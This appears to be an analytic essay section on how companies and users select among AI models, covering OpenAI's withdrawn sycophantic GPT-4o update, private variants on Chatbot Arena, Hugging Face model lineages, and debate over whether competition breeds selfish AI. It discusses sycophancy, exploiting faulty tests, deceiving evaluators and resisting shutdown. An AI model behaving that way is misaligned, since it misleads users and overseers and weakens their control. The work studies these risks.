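In a later clarification, the model's author stressed that motives matter even when they produce the same behaviour in training. A system that exploits faulty tests out of narrow habit may do nothing unusual elsewhere, while one that wants power could act very differently given the opportunity. The author also conceded that the model leaves out reflection. An AI system that thinks about its own goals might revise them for reasons unrelated to reward or deployment, and this could be the main influence on its goals. Memory and communication between copies could have a similar effect by letting goals spread and change after release, when neither the training reward nor the original inspection applies.

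## Observation: how companies and users select among trained models

In April 2025 OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users both to train an update to its GPT-4o model and to help decide whether to release it. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Companies rarely publish much about the models they reject, so this is one of the few commercial cases in which outsiders can see something of both the training of a model and the decision to release it.

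### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The main first-hand source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reinforcement learning reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

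*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the model. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers created many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, and the company kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these on some users. A version that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

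| Stage | What OpenAI used | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Several reward signals, now including thumbs ratings | Probably a push towards agreeable responses |
| Offline evaluations | Tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Best of the candidates |
| Hands-on testing | Expert testers' impressions | Slightly "off" |

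The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the user trials. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

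The training signal and the release decision probably pushed the model in the same direction. Both used thumbs ratings, and the A/B tests also counted return visits. A rating covers one response, while a return visit can also reflect later effects of a conversation, much as selection responded to later rewards in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But HH also did well on daily return, so a longer-term measure wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

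How much the choice itself added is unknown. When a company releases one candidate and drops the rest, the selection term in the Price equation is the difference between the released model's trait and the candidates' average:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) = z_{\text{HH}} - \bar z$$

If all the candidates had learned to be equally sycophantic, this would be zero, and training would explain the whole increase. Neither account includes sycophancy scores for HH or its rivals. There is therefore good evidence that the release decision failed to oppose the trait, but weaker evidence that it reinforced it. Running the same sycophancy test on several snapshots from each training run, including the rejected runs, would settle the question.

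The withdrawal was another act of selection. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning users to GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also too sycophantic, but going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

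OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI was still under the pressure that had favoured HH, but it now also had a test that counted against sycophantic models.

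Some people doubt that such pressure has had much effect so far. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* estimates the strength of A/B testing at one bit of information per proposed update, but warns that this strength may grow as companies compete to personalise their products. The estimate covers only the choice between models, not the user ratings that enter the training reward.

### Private variants on a public ranking

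Companies also choose among models using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The ranking gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ that best explains the votes, assuming that:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that providers could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking.

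The size of the advantage from testing many variants is disputed. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 variants is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which would imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants after 3,000 votes.

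Part of the disagreement is about which gains are unfair. Some of the spread in scores between variants is luck in the votes, and LMArena points out that the advantage from this luck disappears as new votes come in after release. The rest comes from real differences between the variants, and LMArena thinks it is good if the ranking helps a company find its best model.

Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real ranking. In the first, they entered two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals extend roughly 20 points either side of each score. If they are the usual 95% intervals, identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. In the second test, two different variants of a 32-billion-parameter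 model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation, but this is only one pair.

Even a real gain in votes may not be a gain in quality. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that the Llama 4 model it ranked was a version customised for human preference. LMArena had to add the downloadable version separately, so the original score was for a different model from the one developers could use.

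Testing models on the ranking can also give a provider training data, because it receives the prompts that visitors send to its models. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To see how useful such data could be, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the ranking, using another language model as judge.

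| Training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment can't predict a model's place on the ranking. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a company could train towards the Arena's prompts and then choose a variant by Arena votes, and both steps would favour whatever Arena visitors like. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do use the data this way, but they have no direct evidence of it.

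LMArena denies favouring large companies and says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows. If a provider tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes after release. This should remove most of the luck from the score, but not any advantage from a style that voters like.

### Model families on Hugging Face

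After a company publishes a model's weights, other people can select it by building on it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of such models, and traced which models developers had made from which others. One IBM model, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of the 18 models made directly from it had descendants of their own.

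The traits in this study, such as licence, languages and task, come from each model's description. They don't include behaviour, so the study can't show whether flattery or cheating passes from parent to child model.

Fine-tuned models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child kept 80% of its parent's traits and replaced the rest at random, two siblings would share only about 64% of their traits. The developers must therefore have tended to make the same changes independently.

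| Trait | Parent and child differ | Usual direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 15% of pairs | From restrictive or commercial to more open |
| Task | 23% of pairs | From extracting features towards generating text and classifying |
| Languages | Not a simple yes or no | Fewer languages, most often English |
| Documentation | Not a simple yes or no | About half as long, and more often automatic |

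Laufer and colleagues suggest that these changes reflect market pressures and developers' habits. In the Price equation, however, changes between parent and child belong to the transmission term. Calculating the selection term requires data on whether models with a given trait have more children, which the study doesn't report.

We can estimate both terms from the figures on documentation. A child's description is about half as long as its parent's, or about 5,000 characters shorter, so parents' descriptions must average about 10,000 characters, counting each parent once per child. The average for all descriptions on the site is about 3,600. The transmission term is therefore about −5,000 characters and the selection term about +6,400. These estimates are rough because the site-wide average includes both the children and models with no recorded relatives.

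Models with long descriptions are probably chosen more often because well-funded developers write long descriptions and also release the most capable and best-known models. Hardly anyone would choose a model for the length of its description. The shortening of descriptions can be explained by common fine-tuning software, which writes them automatically.

The same problem affects attempts to infer what users want from what they download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, those made by continued pretraining 16%, and compressed versions 4%. Price, marketing, hardware and software defaults can all affect these shares. The most downloaded model in the data of Laufer and colleagues detects explicit images, a job that software probably does automatically. To measure how a behavioural trait affects popularity,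 researchers would need to compare models that differ only in that trait, and neither study does this.

Users' choices are even harder to separate from the company's for ChatGPT, because GPT-4o was the default model and hundreds of millions of people received each update without choosing it.

### Does competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between AI developers will produce selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend this. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions.

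According to this argument, several traits would help a system spread. A business agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more and win more customers. A system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. A system can also spread by only appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they already believe. Careful developers can't prevent this on their own, because less careful ones may outcompete them.

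In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but they compare AI development to breeding animals, as the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares do. They argue that selfishness is typical of blind selection, in which nobody controls reproduction, whereas people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. They add that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality.

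Hendrycks could answer that a system might deceive the developers who select it. Boudry and Friederich think this reply is close to circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Sycophancy gets around part of this defence, because it can mislead a breeder without any hidden goal. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which people control how resources are allocated. If deceiving evaluators adds to the fitness a system gets from its real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception. For example, a system with ability 70 that gains 10 points by misleading its evaluators beats an honest system with ability 75.

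In *The Selfish Machine*, a separate post, Boudry (2025) argues that competition can even make products safer, as it did in aviation, because customers avoid dangerous airlines. The GPT-4o case is a partial counterexample, because flattery pleases the people it may harm, whereas a plane crash frightens customers. Users in the trials preferred the more flattering model. Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power, the other example, largely to public fear and strict regulation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of customers' choices. Public complaints did make OpenAI withdraw HH, but only after the full release.

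*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts that AI systems will become sycophantic rather than domineering because people select them for usefulness, and that the danger is chatbots confirming people's unrealistic beliefs. This seems to be the best-supported conclusion for current chatbots. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, so the GPT-4o case fits both views. He was also concerned that people may become reluctant to give up a system they depend on, and the users who missed the older, more flattering ChatGPT are a mild example.

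None of these cases involves a system seeking power or resisting replacement, but this is weak evidence against Hendrycks's argument. Arena votes, download counts and model descriptions wouldn't reveal such behaviour, and selection among released models may so far have been too weak to produce it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's leading systems, and says that replacement by developers and users could matter more in future.

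Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they began copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI that can evolve in this way may emerge soon. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such AI is further off than they suggest.

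People still make all the copies of open models and select among them as breeders do, but these many breeders have different aims. Laufer and colleagues found that developers often gave fine-tuned models looser licences than the parent model's, sometimes apparently in breach of its terms. A company that publishes a model's weights therefore has little control over what later developers select for.
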